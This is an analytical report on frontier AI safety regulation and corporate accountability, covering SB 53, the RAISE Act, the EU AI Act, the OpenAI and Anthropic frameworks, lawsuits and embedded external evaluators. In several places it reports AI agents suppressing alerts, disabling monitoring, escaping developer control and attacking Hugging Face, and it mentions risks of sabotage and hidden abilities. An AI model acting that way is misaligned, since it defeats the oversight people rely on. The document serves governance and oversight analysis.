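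Each large developer must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The law defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model helping with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a serious crime or cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's or user's control.

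The framework must describe how the company approaches ten subjects, including setting capability thresholds, choosing safeguards, reviewing those safeguards before a release or extensive internal use, protecting model weights and using outside assessors. The law itself doesn't set thresholds or require any particular safeguard. Read literally, it would let a company write that it will ask outsiders for advice whenever it sees fit.

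When a company releases a new model, it must publish a summary of its risk assessments and the steps it took to follow its framework. It may not make a materially false or misleading statement about whether it followed the framework or how it manages catastrophic risk. Reasonable statements made in good faith are exempt.

The penalty section of California's law, reproduced in Counsel Stack's *California § 22757.15* (2025), expressly covers a developer that "fails to comply with its own frontier AI framework". Only the attorney general can sue, and the penalty for each violation depends on its severity, up to $1 million. The good-faith exemption applies only to statements, so a company that sincerely misread its framework could still owe a penalty for breaking it.

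### The company still writes the rule

A company must review its framework every year and can change it at any time. If the change is material, the company must publish the new text and a justification within 30 days. No one has to approve the change, and the law sets no standard for the justification.

In the earlier example, a framework requires a filter against biological weapons requests for every model above a certain threshold, and the executives want to release such a model without the filter.

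| What the executives do | Could California fine the company? |
|---|---|
| Release the model and admit that the filter is missing | Yes, for breaking the framework |
| Release the model and report full compliance | Yes, for breaking the framework and for a false statement |
| Delete the requirement, release the model the next day and publish the change with a reason | No |
| Conclude that the model is below the threshold | Only if they departed from the framework in reaching that conclusion |
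| Adopt a framework that never required a filter | No, if it covers the ten subjects |

In the first section's terms, SB 53 raises P, the expected penalty for a breach, and barely affects A, the cost of amendment. It also raises R, the cost of reinterpretation, because a judge can now decide what the framework means. Before 2026, a company that adopted a strained reading of its own policy risked only criticism.

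An earlier version of the bill was stricter, according to the bill history in CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025). It would have required companies to describe their testing procedures "in specific detail" and, from 2030, to hire an independent auditor every year to check whether they had followed their own protocols. Legislators dropped both requirements before passing the bill, so the attorney general can't rely on these audits to find out about a breach.

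The law's reporting rules also have a gap for models that companies haven't released. A developer must tell the state about a "critical safety incident", but most of the definitions require death, injury or a catastrophe. The only other definition covers models that deceive their developer, and it excludes evaluations designed to elicit that behavior. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) cites a Politico report that the Hugging Face attack fell outside the law's disclosure and enforcement rules. OpenAI, which had opposed SB 53, asked California in August to extend it to models in training and evaluation. Its proposal covered only incidents in which a model could get past another organization's security and expose confidential information.

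### New York and the European Union

New York's RAISE Act will impose nearly the same duties from January 1, 2027. The amended text in the New York State Senate's *Transparency requirements* (2026) copies most of California's wording, including the 30-day deadline for publishing changes. But it requires a framework that "describes in detail" how the company "handles" each subject, while California's law requires only a description of how the company "approaches" it. A vague framework that satisfies California's law could therefore violate New York's. Developers must also file a disclosure with a state office, and the Senate text sets a penalty of $1,000 for each day they fail to do so.

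The European Union's AI Act goes further, because it imposes duties that don't depend on what a company has promised. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models must evaluate them, reduce "systemic" risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. DLA Piper (2025) notes that the EU presumes a model poses such risks if training it took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold.

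A Code of Practice, published in July 2025, sets out one way to comply with the EU's AI Act. Companies that sign its safety chapter, as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have, agree to write a framework that defines risk tiers and states which level of risk they will accept. They also agree to continue developing or selling a model only if its risks are acceptable by those criteria. The companies choose the criteria, but they must show the full framework to the European Commission's AI Office. Meta refused to sign the code, so it has to show another way that it complies.

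| | California | New York | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who enforces it | Attorney general | Attorney general, with a state office for disclosures | European Commission |
| Start | January 2026 | January 2027 | Duties in August 2025, fines from August 2026 |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones | 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |
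| Can it stop a release? | SB 53 provides only for fines | The framework duties don't require approval | The Commission can restrict or recall a model |

Only the European penalties grow with the size of the company. The Commission gained the power to impose them so recently that nobody knows how strictly it will judge a framework.

### Could federal law override the states?

Congress has considered blocking state AI laws more than once. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to strip a ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill. When supporters tried again that November with the annual defense bill, 36 attorneys general signed a letter opposing it. The signatories came from Republican-led states such as Utah, Idaho and Tennessee as well as Democratic-led ones, according to the California Attorney General's Office.

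In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. A president can't repeal a state law by executive order, and as of early December 2026 neither Congress nor a court appears to have overridden SB 53.

A federal law could also be stricter than the state laws. Under *The Frontier Act* (2026), a bill drafted in the U.S. House of Representatives in July, licensed outside organizations would assess whether the largest developers' frameworks were adequate. California's attorney general can ask only whether a company followed its framework, even if the framework was weak.

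### Separate documents for the law

OpenAI and Anthropic have each written a document for regulators and kept their older framework as a voluntary policy. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published on May 28, 2026, states that it is "designed to meet the baseline legal requirements" of several laws. It is OpenAI's framework under SB 53 and a public summary of the framework the company wrote under the European code.

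Not For Private Gain calls the legal document a "watered-down version" of the Preparedness Framework and lists what OpenAI left out. The document is broader in other respects.

| Subject | Preparedness Framework (voluntary) | Frontier Governance Framework (enforceable under SB 53) |
|---|---|---|
| A model with Critical capability | OpenAI must halt development until it has specified safeguards | No promise to halt |
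| Outside experts | OpenAI works with them on tests of models and safeguards | OpenAI "may solicit and obtain input" |
| Safety Advisory Group | Assesses thresholds and safeguards | Not assigned these tasks |
| Models used only inside OpenAI | Covered | Mostly not covered |
| Harmful manipulation | Dropped as a main category in 2025 | One of four risk categories |
| Loss of control | Not assessed as a separate category, according to the Midas Project, a watchdog group | One of four risk categories |

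The four categories match those in the European code, so regulation probably made OpenAI commit to assessing two risks that its own framework had left out or dropped. But the promise most likely to delay a model, that OpenAI won't keep developing a Critical model without specifying safeguards, is missing. Breaking that promise would violate the Preparedness Framework, but SB 53's penalty for violating a framework would apparently not apply.

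The law's ban on misleading statements would still apply, because it covers a company's management of catastrophic risk in general. OpenAI could violate the ban by falsely claiming to have followed the Preparedness Framework. The fuller framework that OpenAI wrote for the European code may also contain stronger promises than the public summary.

OpenAI says the Preparedness Framework includes "internal practices that go beyond current legal requirements", while the newer document deals with specific regulations. Anthropic made a similar distinction when it published its Frontier Compliance Framework in December 2025. That document meets the requirements of SB 53, while the Responsible Scaling Policy still sets out what Anthropic thinks good practice should be, even where this differs from the law. The compliance framework covers cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, sabotage by AI and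 loss of control.

These are reasonable explanations. A voluntary policy can include goals that a company isn't sure it can meet, such as those in Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap, and few lawyers would let a client turn such goals into legal duties. Anthropic has also proposed that the law require companies to certify publicly that they comply with their frameworks, which SB 53 doesn't require. But having two documents lets executives decide which promises the state can enforce. Anyone who reads a strict rule in a company's voluntary policy now has to check whether it also appears in the legal document.

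### The Midas Project's allegations

The Midas Project has twice accused OpenAI of violating SB 53. The first accusation concerned GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that OpenAI released in February 2026. It was the first model OpenAI rated High for cybersecurity. The group argued that under the Preparedness Framework this rating required safeguards against the model acting deceptively, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities, and that OpenAI did not appear to have put them in place. At the time, OpenAI had not yet published its separate legal document.

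As Nolan reports, OpenAI replied that it needed those safeguards only if a model also had long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. It believed GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this ability. The company called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and said it had clarified the meaning in the safety report released with the model. It had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy, so it relied on indirect tests and expert judgment, including that of its Safety Advisory Group.

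Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, read the same documents and wrote that the rule "doesn't look ambiguous to me." The Midas Project added that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model had already topped international rankings for completing tasks autonomously, so the company could not be sure the new one lacked that ability. It also thought OpenAI should have clarified an unclear rule before releasing the model.

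OpenAI's reading may be what its staff had always meant, but the company announced it when it had a model ready that it would have had to hold back under the other reading. A court could decide which reading is right, and under SB 53 OpenAI's good faith would not excuse a breach. The attorney general's office declined to say whether it was investigating.

The allegations from September are simpler. In the Frontier Governance Framework, OpenAI said it would assess each new model and assign it a risk tier from one to three in each of the four categories. The tier determines which safeguards OpenAI has committed to use. In *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*, Forlini (2026) reports that OpenAI published no tiers for the preview of GPT-5.6 in June, GPT-5.6 itself in July or GPT-6 Astra in September. The reports on these models had no sections for the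 four categories.

OpenAI said it was "confident" that it complied with SB 53. It cited its published safety findings and called its Preparedness Framework the foundation of its approach. It had assessed the models under that framework and rated Astra Critical for cyberattacks. The Midas Project replied that this assessment left out loss of control, which had become a pressing concern after the Hugging Face attack.

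OpenAI might be able to show that it assigned the tiers internally. That would weaken the claim that it ignored its framework, but SB 53 separately requires a summary of each assessment's results when a model comes out. The Cyber rating for Astra tells readers much of what a tier would, but OpenAI published nothing comparable for loss of control. On the public record, this allegation looks stronger than the one about GPT-5.3-Codex, because it depends much less on interpreting an unclear sentence.

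Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, told Fortune that it is "totally up to" companies "to choose what the rules are" and that they then have to follow through. The Midas Project's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* concludes that AI companies tend to abandon their safety promises when keeping them would delay a release. The missing tiers don't fit that pattern very well, because working out twelve ratings would hardly have delayed three releases, unless a high rating would have required safeguards that OpenAI didn't have.

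### The federal inquiry into safety claims

A company's voluntary statements can also create legal risk under ordinary consumer law. On September 30, 2026, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) confirmed that it was investigating how AI products could harm consumers. The companies under investigation include OpenAI and Anthropic. Brinsa (2026), in *AI Safety Promises Are Becoming Federal Evidence*, cites a CBS News report that the inquiry began in the summer, before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack. The New York Post reported that the agency was drafting formal demands for documents and testimony. The FTC also planned to ask METR, which had investigated the attack, for information.

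The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has not said which products or statements it is examining. Section 5 of the FTC Act prohibits unfair or deceptive business practices. A statement is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to them, and a company needs a reasonable basis for a factual claim before making it. Brinsa gives "sandboxed" and "monitored" as examples of claims that someone could test. If a company falsely told business customers that its agents ran in isolated environments, the FTC could bring a case under Section 5 without showing that the company had violated any AI law.

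The FTC usually can't fine a company for a first deceptive statement, but it can obtain an order that governs the company's conduct for up to 20 years. Facebook agreed to such an order on privacy in 2012 and paid $5 billion in 2019 to settle charges that it had violated the order. The easiest way for executives to escape a safety promise is to amend it, and they could not amend an order like this without going through the FTC.

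### California's lawsuit against OpenAI

On November 16, 2026, Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI and its Foundation over the Hugging Face attack and related incidents. The first page of the complaint cites California's Unfair Competition Law, which forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and the state's public nuisance law, but not SB 53.

SB 53 would have been a poor fit for this case because its reporting rules apparently didn't cover the attack and it provides only for fines. The two laws Bonta chose let him ask a judge to order changes in how OpenAI tests its models. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that he also wants penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant, restitution, and any profits from the alleged violations. The Unfair Competition Law lets a plaintiff treat a breach of another law as an unlawful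 practice, so a future plaintiff could use it to sue over a breach of SB 53 and seek an order requiring a company to follow its framework.

The case relies heavily on OpenAI's own statements. California Attorney General Bonta contrasts the company's assurances about monitoring and secure test environments with its later admissions. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) describes two of these admissions. In October, OpenAI reported that agents it used internally had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring. About a month later, it published research finding that more capable models are harder to supervise. Bonta also alleges that OpenAI "failed to comply with its own internal policies" and removed safeguards from experimental models while telling the public that it tested them under strict control.

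OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, said the lawsuit appeared to single out the company for a problem that every major AI laboratory has found. He pointed to the technical and independent reports OpenAI had published and the safeguards it had added since July. The court has not ruled on any of the allegations.

Using a company's reports against it could discourage other companies from publishing their own. But disclosing too little is also risky, and Bonta accuses OpenAI of that too. He says it admitted to investigators that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, but had told the public about only 27 incidents. He also says it answered his subpoenas with blog posts and redacted messages.

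If Bonta wins on the claim about misleading statements, voluntary frameworks will carry more legal weight in California than SB 53 gives them. Unlike an investor suing for fraud, he would not have to show that anyone lost money when the truth came out. Four nonprofits are trying to use the same law against five AI companies in Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026).

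### Could the fines outweigh the gain?

In the first section's example, obeying a rule would delay a model and cost the company $200 million. For fines to match that cost, the company would have to expect the maximum penalty for 200 separate violations under SB 53, or 68 under New York's law. Releasing one model without one filter might count as a single violation.

The maximum European fine, 3% of worldwide revenue, is large enough to affect executives' decisions. For a company with $50 billion in revenue, it would be $1.5 billion. Executives who put the chance of that fine above about 13% would do better to accept the delay. If the Commission restricted or recalled the model, they would also lose the gains they expected from releasing it early.

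California's $2,500 penalties can add up to a large sum, depending on how a judge counts violations. Counting 80 incidents against each of two defendants would bring the total to $400,000. If a judge instead counted every Californian who had received a misleading statement, and 10 million had, the theoretical maximum for one defendant would be $25 billion. Judges have discretion and would not impose anything like that, but in *People v. Johnson & Johnson* (2022) a California appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties over misleading statements about medical implants, or $1,250 for each of about 240,000 violations.

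SB 53's fines could still affect decisions where complying costs less than the fine. Assigning risk tiers to a model probably costs far less than the full $1 million penalty, so a company that expected to pay that penalty would assign them. If OpenAI did break this rule, its executives either overlooked it or thought a fine unlikely. As of early December 2026, Bonta does not appear to have brought a public case seeking SB 53's own penalties, so they have had little reason to think a fine more likely.

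SB 53's penalties apply only to the developer. Florida's attorney general is suing OpenAI in a consumer-protection case about ChatGPT's effects on users, and also wants to hold its chief executive, Sam Altman, "personally liable". PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026) reports that the state named Altman as a defendant and is seeking up to $10,000 per violation.

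### Does a duty to comply discourage strong promises?

A company gets no legal credit under SB 53 for promising more than the minimum. A strict framework creates more ways to violate the law, while a vague one that covers the ten subjects is just as lawful and much safer for the company. A careful lawyer would therefore advise a company to keep its firmest promises out of the framework, because the state can enforce it.

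OpenAI's two frameworks look like the result of such advice, since only the voluntary one contains a promise to halt development. The law may have had less influence on Anthropic's decision to drop its pause commitment in February 2026, although the change came only weeks after SB 53 took effect. Holden Karnofsky had begun pushing for it a year earlier, before the law passed. Anthropic also had a separate compliance framework by the time it made the change, so keeping the commitment in its voluntary policy would not have exposed it to SB 53's penalty for breaking a framework.

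The size of the fines is a problem for this argument, because if a $1 million fine is too small to stop executives from breaking a rule, it should also be too small to stop them from writing one. But companies have other reasons to avoid enforceable promises. Whatever the fine, a finding that a company broke a safety law would damage its reputation, give other plaintiffs evidence and perhaps worry customers. Those consequences might also make executives keep the promises their companies still make.

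The duty to comply probably does more good at companies that had promised little. A developer with no framework now has to write one and faces some legal risk if it ignores it. At companies that already had detailed policies, the law has made some promises enforceable, but executives can still keep the most demanding ones voluntary. Legislators could prevent this by requiring every framework to state when the company will stop developing or releasing a model, and by making companies wait before a weaker framework takes effect.

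## Can employees and outside assessors hold executives to the rules?

California can fine a company for breaking its safety framework only if officials learn of the breach. Employees usually know first, and they can report it inside the company, tell a regulator, or resign and speak publicly. In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI also began giving outside assessors access to their internal systems.

### Reporting a breach inside the company

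Under Anthropic's RSP, staff can report a suspected breach, anonymously if they wish, to the Responsible Scaling Officer or to an executive who doesn't answer to that officer. Anthropic promises to investigate promptly, fix any problem it confirms and protect the person who reported it from retaliation. The board hears about all reports every quarter, including those the company couldn't confirm. If Anthropic confirms a breach that poses a material safety risk, it must tell the board promptly and may tell the public.

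When a report concerns the officer's own conduct, the possible recipients must include at least one board member. The RSP has no such rule for reports about the chief executive, who approves releases together with the officer.

Staff can report only what they know about. Until July 2026, Anthropic promised to share unredacted Risk Reports with all employees who had regular clearance. Version 3.4 reduced this to at least 200 people, and the rest get a lightly redacted copy. Anthropic explained that some of the information is highly sensitive and the company is growing. The change is a sensible precaution against leaks, but it means fewer people can notice if executives have omitted something.

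AIWI, a group that supports AI whistleblowers, points out that the reporting policy covers only suspected breaches of the RSP, and that Anthropic's policies on other misconduct were not public. If an engineer thinks a model is too dangerous to release but the executives have followed every required step, there is no breach to report. When Anthropic dropped its pause commitment, it also narrowed what its staff could report. An update in early 2026 did let employees ask informally whether something might violate the policy.

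OpenAI's newest procedure deals with misbehavior by models. Fried and Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI discloses six new AI safety incidents*, report that any employee may flag a suspected case. OpenAI aims to disclose simple cases within six business days and those that need a minor investigation within 12. The earliest of the six incidents it disclosed in September dated from the previous October, so meeting these deadlines would be much faster. An employee whose request to disclose a case is rejected can appeal to senior leadership, so the decision stays with executives.

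### What the law protects

SB 53 protects employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. Their company may not punish them for telling the attorney general, a federal authority or a manager about a violation of the act, or about a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. It also may not use a contract to stop them from reporting. Breaking a framework violates the act, so these employees can also report their company if they reasonably believe it has broken its framework.

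Large developers must also provide a channel for anonymous reports, update the reporting employee every month and share the reports with officers and directors every quarter, withholding each report from anyone accused in it. If a dismissed employee shows that making a report contributed to the dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the person anyway.

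These provisions don't protect someone who goes to a newspaper. They also cover only certain staff, though California's general whistleblower law protects any employee who reports a suspected violation of law to the government. OpenAI's promise to halt development of a Critical model is only in its voluntary framework, so an employee who reported a broken promise might have to show that the breach also created a catastrophic danger.

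### OpenAI's exit agreements

Until May 2024, OpenAI had a powerful way to keep former employees quiet. Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that month that the company asked departing staff to sign an agreement never to criticize it or reveal that the agreement existed. Those who refused to sign, or who signed and then broke the agreement, could lose their vested equity, the stake in the company they had already earned.

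For many departing employees, their equity was most of what they owned. Daniel Kokotajlo, the researcher who later disclosed Microsoft's tests in India, refused to sign when he left in April 2024. The New York Times put the equity he risked at about $1.7 million. Few people would give up that much to describe a missed safety test, and an outsider who heard no complaints from former staff could easily have concluded they had none.

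Sam Altman wrote that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity, that he had not known about the clause and that he was embarrassed by it. Vox then published company documents with his signature that gave OpenAI the power to cancel equity. His signature doesn't prove he had read every provision, but the documents made it harder to blame the clause on a junior lawyer's mistake.

Within a week of the first report, OpenAI told former employees that it would not cancel their vested equity. It released them from the promise not to criticize the company, except where the promise was mutual, and said it would remove the clause from its standard exit papers. Executives had kept the arrangement until it was exposed, so publicity very probably changed their decision. The change was also easy for OpenAI to make, since it didn't delay any product.

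In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of AI companies, most of them from OpenAI, published an open letter asking companies to allow criticism and anonymous reports. In July, whistleblowers complained to federal securities regulators that OpenAI's agreements with its staff had discouraged them from contacting the government.

Anthropic had also used non-disparagement clauses in some severance agreements. Sam McCandlish, one of its co-founders, said in July 2024 that the company was removing them from its standard agreements and would not enforce old ones against people who raised safety concerns. In its current RSP, Anthropic promises not to impose such clauses in a way that could discourage employees, candidates or former employees from "publicly raising safety concerns". Any agreement with a non-disparagement clause must leave the signer free to raise safety concerns and to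 reveal that the clause exists. Ordinary duties of confidentiality still apply, so a former employee can say that a model is unsafe but may not be free to publish the test results needed to persuade others.

### The resignations of autumn 2026

Jacob Coxon, a researcher, resigned from Anthropic in September 2026. According to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #81*, Coxon warned that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science work, personally estimated the risk of extinction within a decade at more than 10%, but judged current models to be low-risk. His judgment about current models addresses criticism of those models better than criticism of the company's direction.

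By early October, David Robinson had left OpenAI, where he had led the writing of its safety reports. Digital Market Reports' *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns* says he called the company's culture "broken". OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slows down when needed. It could cite its August pause as evidence, but Robinson was better placed than most people to compare the company's published reports with what its staff knew.

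Both resignations drew attention to the companies, but there is no public evidence that either one delayed a model or restored a promise. In May 2024, by contrast, Piper had a specific clause and documents that executives could not explain away, and OpenAI could fix the problem with a letter. A company can't fix a "broken" culture with a letter, and outsiders can't easily check whether it has tried to fix it.

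### Should safety-minded staff leave?

On October 8, the AI scientist Yoshua Bengio published *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*. One argument for leaving is that skilled, cautious employees help a company build the models they worry about and make it look more responsible than it is. They also have a financial reason to stay quiet while they own its stock, and executives can get used to objections from employees who never act on them.

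The argument for staying is that influence depends on access. Someone who resigns can no longer read an unredacted Risk Report, run a test or file a noncompliance report. Suppose 20 employees know about a breach and each has an independent 10% chance of reporting it. The chance that at least one does is about 88%. If the 15 most worried employees have already left, it falls to 41% even if each of the other five still has a 10% chance of reporting, and their chances are probably lower.

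The arguments for resigning and for staying apply to different situations. One researcher who resigns is easy to replace, but OpenAI's board gave way in 2023 after nearly the whole staff threatened to leave. Employees who agreed in advance on what would make them resign together would have much more leverage than any of them alone. Staying preserves an employee's influence only if executives sometimes change a decision because of it, and staff can judge that better than outsiders can.

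### Reviews under Anthropic's policy

Outside reviewers don't depend on the company for their salaries or stock. One of the two kinds of review in Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) is a yearly check on whether the company followed its procedures. Anthropic doesn't promise to publish the result.

The external review of Risk Reports is more thorough because the reviewer also judges the company's reasoning. Anthropic picks the reviewer after consulting the board, and the Trust must approve the choice. Neither the reviewing organization nor the people doing the work may have a financial interest in Anthropic. Those people also can't live with anyone at Anthropic or have family or romantic ties to anyone there. Anthropic can withhold information from the reviewer only to obey the law or protect its legal rights. The reviewer can't disclose confidential information but can otherwise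 publish criticism, including of what Anthropic removed from the public version.

Anthropic has to get this review only if a Risk Report covers a "highly capable" model and the report's redactions would stop an outside researcher from judging the risk. The Trust can request a review in other cases. Anthropic asks the reviewer to publish comments within 30 days of receiving the report, and hopes eventually to have the review finished before the board and the Trust consider the report. For now, the public may not learn that an argument for releasing a model was weak until people are already using it.

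METR had done several such reviews before it began working inside Anthropic. Its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* covers one part of the February 2026 Risk Report and draws on five passages missing from the public version, a draft of an internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions. This was a lot of material, but Anthropic had supplied all of it.

### METR inside Anthropic

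Reviewers who see only finished models or reports can miss problems that arise earlier. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests run just before release could not have caught the Hugging Face attack, and that many risks depend as much on a company's monitoring and habits as on the model.

In September 2026 Dario Amodei promised that Anthropic would give ongoing, "employee-like access" to a team such as METR's, and compared the arrangement to the supervision of banks. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that this access had begun. Six METR employees work in Anthropic's offices with company equipment. Anthropic can't veto their reports, but EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) notes that the company can require them to redact certain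 sensitive findings.

METR published its first report from this work on November 5. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) says that the equivalent of two and a half full-time people spent eleven weeks on it and held about fifteen interviews. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that the evaluators could freely share their main conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative. Anthropic said the redactions removed information that could help other developers go faster. METR disclosed the redactions, so readers knew they had to take much of the argument on trust.

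METR's assessment also matters for the RSP, because a doubled rate of AI progress can meet the policy's threshold for a "highly capable" model. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised if the figure were 1.3 or 3 times. It guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration.

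In August, Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a less certain private version, in which the company's best estimate was just under two but a figure above two was plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators and thought "roughly two" would have told readers more. The public statement may not have been false, but comparing it with the private version required an outsider who had read both.

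METR did not find that Anthropic had crossed its threshold. The RSP requires a comparison with the fastest sustained progress made without much help from AI, and the trend must also seem likely to accelerate further. Anthropic itself decides whether it has crossed the threshold, so METR can publish an estimate of 2 or 3 without triggering any of Anthropic's promises to delay a model.

Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and it works in a research center that hosts some of those employees. Gyges thinks the rules for financial auditors would disqualify many of METR's staff. He also thinks that METR has too few people and that Anthropic can revoke whatever authority it grants. Funding is less of a concern, since METR raised about $71 million in commitments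 in six months. Gyges is right about authority. Anthropic agreed to have METR there and can end the arrangement, whereas a bank can't dismiss its government supervisors.

### OpenAI's four assessors

Altman made a similar promise of employee-like access on September 12. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on November 16, named Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors. Apollo will spend four months looking for signs that models covertly work against their developers, and METR will examine OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far. Transluce will check the company's alignment tests. Goodfire will study what happens inside models during training, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thinks Goodfire's work looks a lot like contract work.

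The table compares Transluce's terms with the arrangements at Anthropic.

| Assessment | Who chooses the assessor | Who pays | What the assessor can see | What the company can keep from the public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's yearly audit | Anthropic | Anthropic commissions it | Whatever it needs to check procedures | Possibly the whole result |
| External review of Anthropic's Risk Reports | Anthropic, with the Trust's approval | The RSP doesn't forbid a fee | Nearly unredacted reports | Confidential information |
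| METR at Anthropic | Anthropic | No payment; free use of models | Internal tools, data and staff | Certain sensitive information |
| Transluce at OpenAI | OpenAI, which also approves individual staff | No payment; OpenAI covers computing and equipment | A few models, selected tests and records | Confidential information and all results on internal-only models |

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week trial and says that Transluce's access is "not comparable" to an employee's. OpenAI decides whether to grant any further access, though Transluce can publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. Transluce can't publish results about internal-only models, which is a serious limit because the model that carried out most of the Hugging Face attack was in internal testing at the time.

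Apollo can't publish something it learned from talking to an employee unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm a finding, Apollo can disclose the refusal. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, but it may not request redactions merely because a finding is unfavorable. It can also ask assessors to delay publication.

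Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026) that only two of the assessors seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI answered that no standards exist yet for such work, that it expects to deepen the relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to people it hasn't approved in advance. OpenAI has a fair reason to be careful, because outside groups can leak too. METR disclosed that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models earlier in the year, though it believed they got nothing sensitive.

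OpenAI still delivered much less than Altman had promised. He set no deadline, so the company may yet provide the rest, and Transluce expects broader access in early 2027. But within just two months, "employee-like" access became a set of limited trials, and nobody had to amend a written policy for this to happen.

### Finding a breach and stopping a release

Employees and outside assessors influence executives mainly by making breaches more likely to be exposed. Suppose, with invented figures, that exposure would cost executives $600 million and obeying a rule would cost them $200 million. If they see a 20% chance of exposure, the expected penalty is $120 million, and they break the rule. If an embedded assessor raises the chance to 50%, the expected penalty is $300 million, and they obey. An assessor makes much less difference if executives can openly amend the rule, because then there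 is no breach to expose.

Exposure can also come too late to stop a violation. An Anthropic engineer might discover on Monday that a model due out on Friday lacks a required filter. The engineer could report it that day, but the company owes the board prompt notice only after it has confirmed the breach and judged the risk material. An external reviewer has 30 days to comment. METR could raise the matter with executives and later publish it, but it cannot hold the model back. The attorney general could seek a fine after the release. That leaves the executives themselves, or directors who hear about the problem in time, to stop the launch by Friday.

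OpenAI's assessors can more directly reach a body with the power to halt a release. Transluce can take a dispute over access or redactions straight to the OpenAI Foundation's Safety and Security Committee, which will also receive its complete findings, including those it can't publish. An assessor who found a missing safeguard in time could therefore give the committee grounds to halt the release. At Anthropic, directors could order a delay, but the RSP doesn't require the company to hold a launch while it investigates an employee's report.
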